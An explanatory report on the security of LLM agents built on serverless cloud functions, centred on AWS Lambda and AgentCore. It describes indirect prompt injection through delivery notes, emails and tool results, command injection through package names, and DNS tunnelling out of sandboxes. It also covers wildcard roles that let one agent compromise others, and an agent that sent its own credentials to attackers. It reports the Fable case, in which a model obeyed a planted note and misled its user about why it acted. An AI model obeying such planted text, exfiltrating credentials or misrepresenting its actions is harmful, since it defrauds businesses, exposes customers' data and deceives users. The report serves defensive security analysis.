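# Security of LLM agents built on serverless functions

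## What is a serverless LLM agent, and what does it expose?

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) repeatedly chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. The model only produces text, so other code has to carry out the actions. In many systems that code is a set of small functions on a cloud platform, each of which starts in response to an event and shuts down some time later. Cloud companies call this "serverless" because the provider runs the servers and the customer supplies only the code. A typical example is a shop's support agent that uses such functions to look up orders and issue refunds.

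A serverless LLM agent combines two familiar security problems. Cloud functions can hold more permissions than they need, and language models sometimes follow instructions that an outsider has planted in the text they read. Together, these problems can let a sentence in a customer's email trigger a call to the payment service under the shop's own credentials.

### Functions, events and roles

Function-as-a-service (FaaS), the main form of serverless computing, is a cloud service that runs a piece of code when an event arrives and bills for the time used. Amazon Web Services (AWS) introduced the best-known example, Lambda, in November 2014. Google's Cloud Run functions (formerly Cloud Functions) and Microsoft's Azure Functions provide the same kind of service.

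A developer uploads a function and connects it to a trigger that determines which events start it. An event can be a web request, a new file in a storage bucket or a message in a queue. Some services send their events directly to AWS Lambda. For others, according to the AWS Lambda FAQ, Lambda polls the source and runs the function for each message it finds. The function starts automatically, so anyone who can add a message to the queue can make it run.

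When an event arrives and no running copy of the function is free, the platform downloads the code, starts an isolated environment and runs the function's start-up code. This delay is called a cold start. According to AWS's *Understanding the Lambda execution environment lifecycle*, it typically affects under 1% of calls and lasts from under 100 milliseconds to more than a second. The remaining calls go to an existing copy, or instance, because Lambda freezes each instance after a call and thaws it for the next. With this warm reuse, objects from start-up stay in memory, files stay in the temporary directory, and unfinished background processes resume. Lambda shuts down each instance after a few hours, even under constant traffic, and a single call can last up to 15 minutes by default.

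Each instance runs in its own microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel, memory and file system. This isolation prevents one instance from accessing another's memory, but it does not limit what the function may do in the rest of the cloud account.

That limit comes from the permissions of the execution role, the cloud identity under which the function runs. AWS's *Managing permissions in Amazon Lambda* distinguishes what a function may do to other resources from who may call it, and the execution role governs only the first. When a developer creates a function in Lambda's web console, the default role allows little more than writing logs, according to AWS's *Defining Lambda function permissions with an execution role*. The developer adds any other permissions. AWS acknowledges that developers sometimes grant more than the function needs while building it, and advises them to remove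 the excess permissions before release.

Running code proves that it holds a role by presenting temporary credentials. On an ordinary cloud virtual machine, the code fetches them from the metadata service, an internal address that provides the credentials for the machine's role. Lambda instead puts them in environment variables, which are named settings that a running program can read. An attacker who can make the code read that address or print those variables can act with the role's permissions until the credentials expire. AWS notes that extensions, add-on processes that run beside the function, share its credentials and environment variables.

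The provider and the customer share the work of securing a serverless agent. For Lambda, AWS's *The Shared Responsibility Model* assigns the infrastructure, the operating system and the application platform to AWS, and the code and its access permissions to the customer. AWS patches the language runtime, such as the Python interpreter, in automatic mode. Customers who choose manual updates have to move to new versions themselves, according to AWS's *Understanding the shared responsibility model for Lambda runtime management*, and customers who package their functions as container images have to rebuild and redeploy those images to get the latest patches. For an agent, the customer is responsible for nearly everything of interest, including the prompt, the tool descriptions, the checks inside each function and the roles. If a refund function accepts any amount, for example, the customer has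 to fix it, because AWS's patches don't change the customer's code.

### A support agent, and one turn of its work

An online shop might run a support agent that customers reach through a chat window on its website or by email. Incoming emails go to a storage bucket, where each new file starts the agent. A hosted model, which a provider runs and the shop calls over the network, chooses the agent's actions. The orchestrator is the code that sends the prompt and tool list to the model, reads the reply and calls the chosen tool. In this system, the orchestrator is also a cloud function. A tool is an action that the orchestrator offers to the model by name, description and argument format. The shop has five tools, and each runs in a separate function with its own execution role.

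| Tool | Arguments the model fills in | What the function needs | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | order number | read access to the orders database | order details, including the customer's delivery note |
| Search documents | search words | read access to the help documents | matching passages |
| Fetch web page | web address | a connection to the internet | the text of the page |
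| Issue refund | order number, amount | the payment key from the secrets store | a confirmation |
| Send email | recipient, subject, body | permission to use the shop's mail service | a confirmation |

The last parts of the system are three data stores. One holds the prompts and tool definitions, another holds secrets such as the payment key, and the third is a conversation memory that lets a customer come back the next day without starting over.

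To use a Lambda function as a tool in AWS's agent services, a developer must define the tool's name, a description of its purpose, and an input schema that lists each argument and its type. The refund tool's description might read "Refunds an order, in full or in part", and its schema might list the order number as a string and the amount as a number. The model receives only this definition of the tool, not the function's code.

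Suppose a customer writes that the mug in order 4471 arrived broken. The message reaches the orchestrator as an event. The orchestrator fetches the standing prompt, the tool definitions and any earlier conversation from the stores, adds the customer's message and sends everything to the model. The model returns a short structured reply naming the order tool and the argument 4471. This reply has no effect on the shop's systems until the orchestrator calls the order function. The platform then starts or thaws an instance under that function's role, and the function receives the arguments as its event, reads the database and returns the order. The orchestrator adds this result to the text so far and sends everything to the model again. The second reply may name the refund tool, the third may name the email tool, and the fourth may be an answer in ordinary prose, which the orchestrator passes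 to the customer. In that case, handling the message takes four calls to the model and three to the tools.

Each of those model calls combines the shop's prompt, the customer's message and whatever the tools have returned. The model receives it all as one sequence and can treat a passage of data as an instruction. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types it into the chat, and indirect when it arrives in content the model reads, such as a web page or the delivery note on an order.

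### Three ways to connect the model to the functions

The main security difference among the common wirings is which component holds the permission to call the functions.

In the simplest arrangement, developers register the functions directly by writing the five tool definitions into the orchestrator's configuration. The orchestrator then calls each function through the cloud's own invoke interface. AWS explains that only the function's owner, or another account with the owner's permission, can use that interface, so the five functions need no public address. However, the orchestrator's role must include permission to call every one of them, so an attacker who takes over the orchestrator can issue refunds without involving the model.

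A gateway takes over that job. It usually relies on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that agents use to discover and call tools on separate servers. AWS offers a gateway as part of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its set of services for running agents. According to AWS's *Core concepts for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway*, the gateway combines Lambda functions, web interfaces and other MCP servers into a single MCP server with one tool list. Several agents can share that list, and a team can add a tool without changing the orchestrator. The gateway calls the functions under its own execution role, so the agent needs access only to the gateway. The gateway's owner can control who else has access by requiring login tokens or AWS identities, or can choose no authorization for development and testing. If the owner leaves the gateway without authorization after launch, anyone who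 can reach its address can use the refund tool.

The gateway can also connect to an outside MCP server. According to AWS, it then discovers every capability the server advertises, which can include ready-made prompts as well as tools. The shop's model then reads descriptions that someone else wrote and may later change.

The gateway passes the refund function the call's arguments and some metadata. AWS lists the metadata as identifiers for the request, the message, the gateway and the target, a version number and the name of the tool. None of these fields identifies the customer in the chat, so the function cannot use them to check that order 4471 belongs to the person requesting the refund. The developers have to supply the customer's identity by another route or check ownership before the call.

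A managed agent runtime also hosts the orchestrator, though the agent still reaches its functions directly or through a gateway. According to AWS's *Host agent or tools with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime*, each user session gets its own microVM for up to eight hours, and AWS terminates the machine and clears its memory when the session ends. An orchestrator on ordinary Lambda, by contrast, may serve one customer after another from the same warm instance. The AWS runtime works with any model, gives each agent its own identity and lets users log in through the company's existing identity service. It also handles the agent's access to outside services such as Slack and GitHub, which concentrates a good deal of control in one place. Although memory is cleared, a persistent file system can preserve the agent's files and installed packages when a session stops and later resumes.

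AgentCore agents can also run on larger virtual machines in the customer's own account, but AWS's *Runtime Instances and capacity providers* cautions that the security and encryption model then differs from the microVMs' model. InfoQ (2026) reported in August that AWS encourages customers to combine the two, with an orchestrator on a microVM handing long-running work to agents on the larger machines. Several specialised agents can share one working directory on these machines. If an attacker's text has influenced a file that one agent writes, the next agent reads it as part of its job.

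The choice of managed runtimes is growing. On 2 December 2026, Amazon presented Claude Managed Agents for Amazon Bedrock, a service for building agents that use Anthropic's models and stay inside the customer's AWS environment (*AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations*, 2026). Google and Microsoft sold comparable hosting in 2025 as Vertex AI Agent Engine and Azure AI Foundry Agent Service.

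### Why teams choose this design

Much of the appeal is cost. A support agent is busy at some hours and idle at others, and an idle function uses no billable computing time. An agent also spends much of each turn waiting for the model. AWS charges for that wait on a standard Lambda function, which is priced by duration, but its newer AgentCore Runtime typically doesn't charge for processor time while the agent waits.

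Small functions also work well as tools. Each does one job, and a company may already have written it, although AWS warns that an existing function needs changes before it can accept the gateway's event format. Each function can also have its own role with narrow permissions. This is an advantage over a single large program that holds every permission, provided the team writes a separate role for each function instead of one broad role for all of them.

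It is harder to say how common the design has become. AWS reports more than 15 trillion Lambda invocations a month, but that total covers every use of the service, not just agents. AWS has also added a form of Lambda that it recommends for agent sandboxes and AI-written code, which suggests there is demand but not how much.

### What the support agent exposes

A system's attack surface is the set of points through which an attacker can send data in, take data out or cause an action. Researchers have formal ways to measure it, but simply listing these points shows that the support agent's attack surface extends well beyond the chat window.

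The web endpoint behind that window has to be public, and requiring a login keeps out only people who are unwilling to open an account. Developers may also leave other endpoints exposed by accident. Lambda can give a function its own web address, with or without authentication. If a developer sets up an unauthenticated address to test the email function and forgets to remove it, outsiders could use it to send mail in the shop's name without going through the model.

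The support address is an event trigger. Anyone who knows it can start the agent, and so can anyone with write access to the bucket where the mail is stored. If an asynchronous call fails, such as one triggered by a storage bucket event, Lambda retries it at least three times, according to AWS. An email that crashes the orchestrator halfway through can therefore reach the model again, and a model that ignored a planted instruction the first time may follow it on a later attempt.

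Text also enters through the tools' results. A customer wrote the delivery note on the order, any of the shop's staff with editing rights could have written the help documents, and the web page could belong to anyone.

The model receives all five tool descriptions on every call, so changing their wording can change what the agent does. Adding an instruction to skip the order lookup to the refund tool's description would work much like adding it to the prompt. AWS lets owners keep these definitions in a storage bucket, so anyone who can write to that bucket may be able to influence the agent.

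The model supplies the eight arguments in the table, so they come partly from whoever wrote the text it read. The input schema catches little, because in the format that AWS documents, a numerical argument has a type and a description but no maximum. If the shop wants a human to approve refunds above 50 euros, it has to enforce that rule in code.

An attacker can gain by reading the stores or writing to them. In the prompt store, an attacker can read the agent's rules or change them. Reading the secrets store gives the attacker the payment key. Conversation memory contains customers' personal details, and text that an attacker plants there returns to the model in a later session. Environment variables are an unofficial fourth store, because developers also keep passwords in them. AWS advises encrypting such values and decrypting them in the function's code, which protects the stored copy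 but leaves the plain text inside the running function. Any place that holds prompts, tool definitions, environment variables, parameters or secrets is a configuration store, because all of these shape the agent.

Each of the six functions, including the orchestrator, has its own execution role, and every running instance holds live credentials. The attack surface also includes the functions' libraries and extensions, and the accounts of everyone who may deploy new code. Lambda can reject a package that lacks an approved signature, but according to AWS this check works only for ZIP archives, not container images. Automatic scaling also exposes the shop's budget, because one message triggers several paid calls.

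Logs hold a second copy of much of this material. Whatever a function prints goes to CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, and traces in AgentCore Runtime add the agent's reasoning steps, tool calls and exchanges with the model. AWS offers the traces for debugging and audit, and investigators will want them after an attack. But the logs and traces can also contain customers' addresses, their complaints and any password that a carelessly written function printed, and people without access to the database may be able to read them.

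Data and money leave the system through the chat reply, the refund, the email and the web request, whose URL can carry data to the server that receives it. An attacker who wants a stranger's order details doesn't need to break into the database if the agent will look them up and email them. Network settings can block some of these routes. AWS notes that a Lambda function connected to a private network has no internet access by default. The order function can work that way, but the web-page function needs internet access to fetch pages.

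## How does text read by the model become an action in the cloud account?

### From a delivery note to a refund

A dishonest customer orders a 45-euro teapot from the shop and writes in the delivery note that the shop has already approved a full refund for the order and that support should issue it at once. The teapot arrives undamaged. A week later, the customer opens the chat and asks only for the delivery date.

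The model's first reply correctly names the order tool. The order function returns the record of order 5120, including the delivery note, and the orchestrator passes the record to the model. The model's input now contains both the shop's real instructions and a passage in the note that reads like a decision by the shop. If the model acts on that passage, its next reply names the refund tool with the arguments 5120 and 45.

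The call fits the refund tool's schema, so the orchestrator forwards it. The orchestrator can't check why the model chose a refund, because the reply contains a tool name and arguments but no record of the passage that prompted them. The cloud platform confirms that the orchestrator's role may invoke the refund function and starts an instance. The function fetches the payment key, which its own role allows, and the payment service accepts the key because it is genuine. The customer gets 45 euros and keeps the teapot, without anyone having stolen a password or broken into a machine.

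Hostile text can reach the model in many other ways. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* lists emails, web pages, uploaded files, code repositories and tool responses. In the shop, the customer could type the false claim into the chat. If someone plants it in the help documents, the search function will return it to every customer whose question matches that passage. The owner of a web page can change its text at any time, even after a member of staff has read it and judged it harmless.

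Event payloads, the data that a platform passes to a function when an event starts it, deserve more suspicion than they usually get. When an email arrives, the event gives the orchestrator the name and location of the new file, and the orchestrator reads the email from the bucket. No customer has logged in, so if the orchestrator then puts the email's text where a chat message would normally go, it gives a stranger the same standing as a customer. An email asking for the details of order 4471 doesn't need to override the shop's prompt, because it looks like an ordinary request to the model, and training against prompt injection gives the model no particular reason to refuse.

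Payloads also contain fields that developers rarely think of as text for the model, such as file names, senders' display names and attachment titles. If the orchestrator's prompt announces a new email by including the sender's display name, the sender has written part of the prompt. A filter that scans only the email body will miss the display name.

### The confused deputy

The refund function is a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its legitimate permissions for someone who lacks them. The programmer Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988, describing a compiler that had permission to write in a system directory that also held the billing records. A user without that permission gave the billing file's name as the destination for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

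The support agent has two such deputies in a row. The orchestrator has permission to call the refund function, and the refund function has permission to use the payment key. The customer with the teapot has neither permission but benefits from both by writing a sentence that the model reads.

The shop should make the refund function accept calls only from the agent, which keeps strangers from calling it directly. But this check would not stop the call in the teapot case, because the agent did make it. Signed requests and shorter-lived tokens would not stop it either, because they too establish which program is calling.

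Information about whom the agent is acting for would be more useful to the function. Stevens (2026), in *Whose Authority Reaches the Tools?*, treats whether a call carries the employee's authority or the agent's own as a separate decision for each tool server. In Stevens's design for an agent on Google's cloud, one query uses an on-behalf-of token, a credential that lets a program act as a particular user. The backend sends email only after approval, and the agent uses its own identity for the data warehouse.

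In the shop, an order function that received the customer's own token could refuse to return anyone else's order, whatever the model had written. That would be a large improvement, but the teapot refund would still go through, because the customer does own order 5120. To stop it, the refund function needs a business rule, such as requiring a recorded return. An attack can also succeed when the agent reads a web page containing hostile text for an honest customer. The call then carries that customer's authority, so the order function correctly returns their address, and the model may email it to the attacker. Incoming emails have no customer token to pass on unless the shop builds a way to verify the sender.

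### A valid call, or a malicious argument

Every call so far has been valid, and the harm came from making it. The security company Reco describes one such case, in which the model Fable worked as a sales assistant. Its system prompt told it to treat customer records as data and never to follow instructions inside them. A note in one record told the agent to look up an unrelated company's deals. Fable ran the query and told the user it did so to make sure "you don't step on an existing deal". The query was well formed and the tool worked as designed. A busy salesperson might not have questioned the explanation, because it sounded considerate.

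Input validation does little against this failure, because a refund of 45 euros on order 5120 has the same arguments whether the teapot arrived broken or the customer invented the damage.

In the other failure, the argument exploits a bug in the function. If the order function pastes the order number into a database query, a "number" containing fragments of query language could return the whole table. If the web-page function accepts any address, an attacker could direct it to an internal service that outsiders can't reach. These flaws are decades older than LLM agents, but the malicious input now arrives through the model, which fills in the argument after reading the attacker's text. Developers who check input from web forms may still trust a neatly structured value because it comes from their company's own agent.

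### The AgentCore flaws: a package name becomes a command

AWS made this mistake in its own agent tools. AgentCore includes a Code Interpreter, a sandbox where agents run code, and AWS's Python software development kit (SDK) has a helper, install_packages(), that adds libraries to the sandbox. Security researcher Sergio Garcia found that a crafted package name could make the helper run other commands. The security company BeyondTrust published the details on 28 September 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials*).

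The helper inserted each package name into an installation command and sent the result to the sandbox's shell, the program that interprets typed commands. Some characters have a special meaning to a shell, such as ending one command and beginning another, so the SDK rejected names that contained any of five such characters. *A Package Name Was All It Took* (Smith, 2026) reports that the list left out the line break, so the shell treated whatever came after one as a new command. AWS's advisory for the flaw, *CVE-2026-12530* (2026), emphasises a different gap in the list, which allowed an installer option to be passed as a package name. Such an option could make the installer download packages from an attacker's server or expose files in the sandbox.

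In April, AWS released a fix that replaced the list of forbidden characters with a pattern for valid package names. This is usually the better method, but the pattern allowed almost anything inside square brackets, where Python's installer expects the names of optional extras. Garcia put a command inside the brackets, and the shell ran it before the installer started.

The second flaw became CVE-2026-16796, and AWS fixed it in July with version 1.18.1, which has a tighter pattern and quotes each name so that the shell reads it as plain text. Quoting addresses the cause. The earlier checks relied on recognising every dangerous name, so Garcia only had to find one they missed. "We just needed a package name the validation would accept," he told Smith. AWS's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026) lists every version before 1.18.1 as affected, while Smith gives a narrower range that starts with the first fix.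 The difference matters little in practice, since AWS says versions 1.1.3 to 1.6.0 have the first flaw anyway.

Mascellino reports that commands run in the sandbox could expose the customer's AWS credentials only under three conditions: text under an attacker's influence had to reach install_packages(), the SDK had to be a vulnerable version, and the customer had to have attached an execution role to a custom Code Interpreter. Garcia's commands could then read the role's temporary credentials and use whatever permissions came with them. The commands did not breach Firecracker, the microVM technology that isolates the sessions, and did not need to, because the credentials were available inside the microVM.

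The first condition is easier to meet than it sounds. BeyondTrust's examples include user-supplied names, untrusted content that an agent processes, and dependency files in an untrusted code repository. A coding agent asked to get a stranger's project running will routinely read the project's dependency list. AWS tells customers who can't upgrade not to pass "untrusted or model-generated input" to the helper, which treats the model's output like input from a stranger. All eight arguments in the support agent's tools belong in the same category.

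Code can also reach Code Interpreter without passing through the agent. Sonrai Security's *AWS AgentCore* points out that each interpreter is a separate cloud resource, which any identity with the right permission can invoke directly. Cleaning up package names in the orchestrator therefore doesn't stop someone with that permission from running code there.

### Function calling compared with MCP

*Bridging AI and Software Security* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) compares two common ways for developers to connect a model to its tools. In the function-calling version, developers registered the tools directly and the tools shared the agent's security context, while in the MCP version a separate server ran them. The researchers gave both versions the same models, hosted on Azure and AWS, and equivalent banking and healthcare tools, and kept the recommended default settings.

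The evaluation ran 3,250 attack scenarios against seven models. Of these scenarios, 40% used one technique against one component, 30% combined techniques, and 30% were chains that moved from one component to the next. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, judged whether each attack had succeeded. It agreed well with human experts on a sample of 300 cases (Cohen's kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement).

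| Attacks that succeeded | Function calling | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 73.5% | 62.59% |
| Against the surrounding software | 87.98% | 57% |
| Against the model | 59% | 68.28% |

MCP looks safer overall, but the overall figures are almost exactly halfway between the two rows below them, so a different mix of attacks could reverse the ranking. Two of the software attacks, intercepting traffic between components and adding unauthorised tools, usually require existing access to the system. A stranger who can only send text to the support agent starts by attacking the model, and function calling did better against those attacks. Gasmi and colleagues attribute MCP's weaker result there to the larger amount of context it passes to the model.

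The shop also differs from the function-calling system in the study because each of its five functions runs separately under its own role, even if the developers register them directly. It therefore has some of the separation that the researchers credit to MCP. Its results against software attacks might be closer to those in the MCP column, but nobody has measured them.

Combining attack techniques raised the success rate from 56% to 70% under function calling but lowered it from 60% to 51.32% under MCP. The researchers attribute the drop to MCP running tools on a separate server, which means an attacker has to compromise several independent parts. This is plausible, but the paper gives conflicting figures for the simple attacks. In a later comparison with other benchmarks, they succeed 45.3% of the time under function calling and 38.7% under MCP, whereas the earlier figures were higher for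 MCP.

The headline result, that chained attacks succeeded 91–96% of the time, is harder to accept. Gasmi and colleagues define the success rate of a chain with *k* stages as the product of the success rates of its stages, each measured after the previous one has succeeded:

ASR(chain) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Adding a stage can't raise the product of the stages' success rates, because no rate can exceed 1. Yet the measured success rate for function calling on Azure rises from 35% with one step to 95% with five. To reach 95%, five stages would each have to succeed about 99% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with a single step that succeeds 35% of the time. Perhaps the longer chains were easier scenarios, or the judge counted partial successes. Either way, the increase doesn't show that a real attacker gains by adding steps.

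The claim about reasoning models has a similar problem. The paper says that more capable models detect threats better but are more exploitable once an attack gets past their defences. It classes o1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 as reasoning models and gives them an average refusal rate of 17.8%. But the two most exploitable models it names, Claude 3.5 with a 75% attack success rate and GPT-4.1 with 72%, aren't in that group. Claude Haiku, a small model also outside that group, refused 18.37% of attacks, slightly above the reasoning models' average. The models differ, but these results are little evidence that reasoning is the cause.

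### How often prompt injection works on newer models

Developers now publish injection rates in system cards, the safety reports that accompany their models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) puts Astra's robustness to indirect injection at 99.79%, up from 96.23%. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports the result for the cheaper GPT-6 Sol. VentureBeat and The Decoder have covered the cards for Anthropic's Claude models. The table converts all the results into attacker success rates.

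| Model | Test | Attacker's success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, one attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser, per attempt, without and with safeguards | 31.5% and 0.5% | VentureBeat |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's test, up to 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
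| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 2.87% | Cross |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 0.21% | OpenAI |

The tests differ too much for the rows to be ranked. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, but 17.8% of first attempts succeeded when it operated a graphical interface. For Opus 4.8, turning on Anthropic's safeguards cut the attack success rate by a factor of about 60. By July, browser attacks looked like a much smaller problem, as attackers failed in all 129 scenarios against Opus 5.

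The support agent has only five tools with short arguments and no desktop or browser to operate, which may put it nearer the easy end. OpenAI retired its test of injection through search and function calls, the closest match to the shop, because recent models had saturated it. The replacement uses attacks from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses to train the models. Astra's 0.21% therefore partly measures resistance to a style of attack seen in training. Gray Swan, an outside security firm, provides a more independent check.

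A shop that answers routine questions about parcels will be tempted by a cheaper model, but on OpenAI's indirect attacks GPT-6 Sol failed about 14 times as often as Astra. A more capable model isn't reliably safer, though. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 says that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5, yet Gray Swan's attackers succeeded against it less often (2.0%, compared with 2.8% for Fable 5). A team therefore has to look up the injection rate of the model it plans to use.

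### What a small rate means at scale

Suppose the shop's agent handles 5,000 messages a day, and one in a hundred carries a serious injection attempt. The injection rate applies only to those 50 messages. About one attempt would succeed every ten days at Astra's rate, and more than one would succeed every day at GPT-6 Sol's.

A single persistent attacker can produce the same effect. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

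1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.0287, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once after 24 emails. With *p* = 0.0021, reaching the same chance takes about 330 emails, which a short script can send in an afternoon if nothing limits the number of messages per sender.

Real attempts aren't independent, however. Attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt, and from that rate the formula predicts a 78.6% chance of a breach after about eight attempts. In the graphical test, it took 200 attempts to reach that figure. The likely reason is that attacks succeed quickly in some situations and almost always fail in others. The shop can't tell from the average rate which kind of situation its refund tool is in. Safeguards lowered the success rate after 200 attempts only to 57.1%.

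TechRepublic cautions that OpenAI's percentages measure successful attempts in its test environments, not the probability of a breach in production. Most people who send hostile emails to a shop are less skilled than GPT-Red, and a hijacked model's call still has to pass the checks inside the function. But a patient attacker can study one shop, learn how its agent words its answers and adjust the emails accordingly.

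One message also gives the model several opportunities to go wrong. In the four-call conversation about the broken mug, a note that arrived with the order record would be in the model's input for the remaining three calls. Coding agents take even more actions per message. *One Prompt, Ten Commands* (Trent, 2026) cites BeyondTrust data in which about 132,000 prompts led agents to request some 1.28 million shell commands in four weeks, though not all of those commands necessarily ran. A person who has to approve nearly ten commands per prompt will soon be approving them without reading them.

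## What can an attacker do with the agent's cloud permissions?

A hijacked model can only trigger the tools on its list. The shop's model has five tools, and the orchestrator has no code for anything else, whatever text the model receives. An attacker who gets the agent's credentials can bypass both the model and its tool list. The credentials work on every cloud service that the execution role covers, including services that no developer made into a tool. The role's permissions then determine how much damage the attacker can do.

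### How a role sets the limit

On AWS, a role's permissions consist of statements that each allow or deny certain actions on certain resources, sometimes under a condition such as the network a request comes from. AWS refuses any request that no statement allows, and a statement that denies a request overrides any that allow it.

Much of the risk depends on how a statement names the resources. The refund function needs to read only one secret, the payment key, so a careful developer names that secret. A wildcard permission uses an asterisk instead of a name and covers every secret in the account, including any that other teams add later.

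Even a role without wildcards allows actions that its function never performs. Suppose the order function checks that the customer owns an order before returning it. That check is in the function's code, but the role permits reading the whole orders database. An attacker with the role's credentials can query the database directly and read every order. The shop's other roles differ widely in how useful they would be to an attacker.

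| Stolen role | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|
| Look up order | read every order, with addresses and delivery notes |
| Search documents | read help documents, most of which customers can see anyway |
| Fetch web page | almost nothing in the cloud account |
| Issue refund | read the payment key and use it directly |
| Send email | write to anyone in the shop's name |
| Orchestrator | call all five functions, and read incoming mail, prompts and conversation memory |

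Although the refund role has only one permission, it is more dangerous than it appears. Any rule that a human must approve refunds above 50 euros is in the function's code, so an attacker who takes the payment key can bypass it by calling the payment service directly. The key also keeps working after the role's credentials expire, until the shop replaces the key.

An attacker who steals the credentials for the orchestrator's role can call the refund function as often as they like with any order number, even if a rule allows only the agent to call it. If the developers had given all six functions one role to save time, credentials stolen from the harmless web-page function would give access to everything in the table.

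### Using the credentials outside the platform

Temporary AWS credentials consist of a key identifier, a secret key and a session token. A program signs each request with them, and AWS checks the signature and the expiry time. Unless somebody has added a condition, AWS doesn't check where the program is running. An attacker can therefore copy the credentials to a laptop and act as the agent from there, bypassing the model, which might have refused some requests.

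CloudTrail, AWS's log of the calls in an account, lists an attacker's calls of this kind under the execution role's identity, according to Elastic's published detection rule *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Execution Role Used Outside Its Runtime*. An investigator would therefore see what looks like the support agent reading the shop's orders database.

The attacker first has to get the strings out of the machine. An agent that can fetch web pages can easily send them out by requesting a page on the attacker's server with the strings in its address. A sandbox without ordinary internet access may still allow lookups in the domain name system (DNS), which turns website names into network addresses. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, used DNS tunnelling to get past the sandbox of AgentCore's Code Interpreter. In this technique, code inside the sandbox hides data in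 the names it looks up, and an attacker who runs the name server for those names reads the data from the queries. BeyondTrust separately reported a DNS bypass in the interpreter's isolated mode, with a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, according to Spcnet.it's *AgentCorruption* (2026).

Credential expiry offers limited protection, since an attacker who can still chat with the agent can ask it for new credentials. Restricting calls by network is more useful. AWS lets the owner of an AgentCore agent attach a resource-based policy, which lists who may call the agent and under what conditions. In AWS's example, a healthcare customer's rules forbid calls from developers' laptops, public endpoints or any network other than the customer's private one, which would block a thief calling from a laptop. But the policy protects only the resource it is attached to, and an attacker working through a hijacked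 agent inside the private network may still satisfy it.

### Agent God Mode: one launch command, four wildcards

AWS's starter toolkit for AgentCore is a command-line tool that deploys an agent with very little work. Its launch command creates the agent's runtime, a memory store and a repository for the container image (the packaged copy of the agent's program and files). It can also create an execution role. Unit 42 deployed a test agent this way and found that the new role's policy contained wildcards where one would expect the test agent's own resources.

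| Permission over | Reach | What a hijacked agent could do |
|---|---|---|
| Container images | every repository in the account | download the code and files of other agents and unrelated programs |
| Memories | every agent's memory store | read or alter other agents' conversations |
| Code interpreters | every interpreter | run code under the interpreter's role |
| Agent runtimes | every agent | start other agents and send them requests |

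Unit 42 named the result "Agent God Mode", because an attacker who controlled one agent could compromise all the others in the account.

To read a store with the memory permission, the attacker has to give the store's identifier, which the toolkit makes from the agent's name and a ten-character suffix. If each character can be any letter or digit, there are 62¹⁰, or about 8 × 10¹⁷, possible suffixes. At a million guesses a second, trying them all would take more than 26,000 years.

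The role's image permission let Unit 42 find another agent's memory identifier. From the hijacked agent, the researchers requested a login token for the account's image registry, then used it to download and unpack the other agent's image. The identifier was in a plain text file of environment settings. Because the role's memory permission used a wildcard, an attacker with the identifier could copy the other agent's conversation history or insert false entries.

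Neither permission looks alarming on its own, because a platform has to download an agent's image to start it and an agent has to access its memory. Developers also don't treat an identifier as a password, so they leave it in configuration files. The identifier protected the memories only as long as nobody could read those files.

An attacker could use code interpreters to gain permissions that the first agent lacked. Each interpreter runs under its own role, not the role of the agent that calls it. All code inside an AgentCore resource takes on the identity of the role attached to it, according to Elastic's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Resource Created with IAM Execution Role*. An attacker could therefore list the interpreters in the account, pick the one with the most powerful role and run code there. This is another confused deputy attack, but here the attacker also supplies the program that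 the deputy runs. For example, if the shop's finance team had an interpreter that could read the accounts, a support agent deployed with the toolkit could have used it.

The permission to invoke runtimes has a similar effect. A company may keep an internal agent off the internet because that agent can change staff records or approve payments. Under the toolkit's role, an attacker could use the public support agent to call the internal agent, and the request would come from an authorised caller.

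Unit 42's researchers ran their script under the role of an agent they already controlled, so their work doesn't cover how an outsider would gain that control. The later steps follow from the policy itself. In *AgentCore or AgentSore*, the security company Mitigant lists the same four wildcards and explains that together they let any agent compromise any other. Palo Alto Networks and Mitigant both sell security products, which gives them a reason to stress the problem, but any customer who used the toolkit could read the same policy in their own account.

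AWS responded to Unit 42's report by adding a warning to the toolkit's documentation that the automatically created roles are intended for development and testing, and that customers should write their own for production. AWS's security team also told Unit 42 that the roles have "a flat permission structure", don't follow least privilege, and "should never be used in a production system".

### AgentCorruption: from one chat message to every agent

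*AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) supplied the missing first step. The security company Zenity published it on 8 October 2026, alongside a talk at the SecTor conference in Toronto. Zenity's researchers had built a simple agent with Strands, AWS's open-source kit for writing agents, and given it the kit's ready-made tool for web requests. When they asked the agent in the chat to fetch its credentials from the metadata service and send them to their server, it did so.

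Inside each agent's microVM, the metadata service supplied the role's credentials to any program that requested them, including the web-request tool. A shell-command tool could also retrieve them, so removing only the web-request tool wouldn't have helped. Zenity's researchers wrote, "The isolation failure is at the platform level, not the tool level".

The phrase "a single prompt" in Zenity's title needs qualification, because the researchers wrote the victim agent themselves and gave it a tool that accepts any address. A production agent with a cautious model might refuse to send credentials to a stranger, at least most of the time. But this attacker types directly into a public chat window and can rephrase a refused request for as long as the owner allows.

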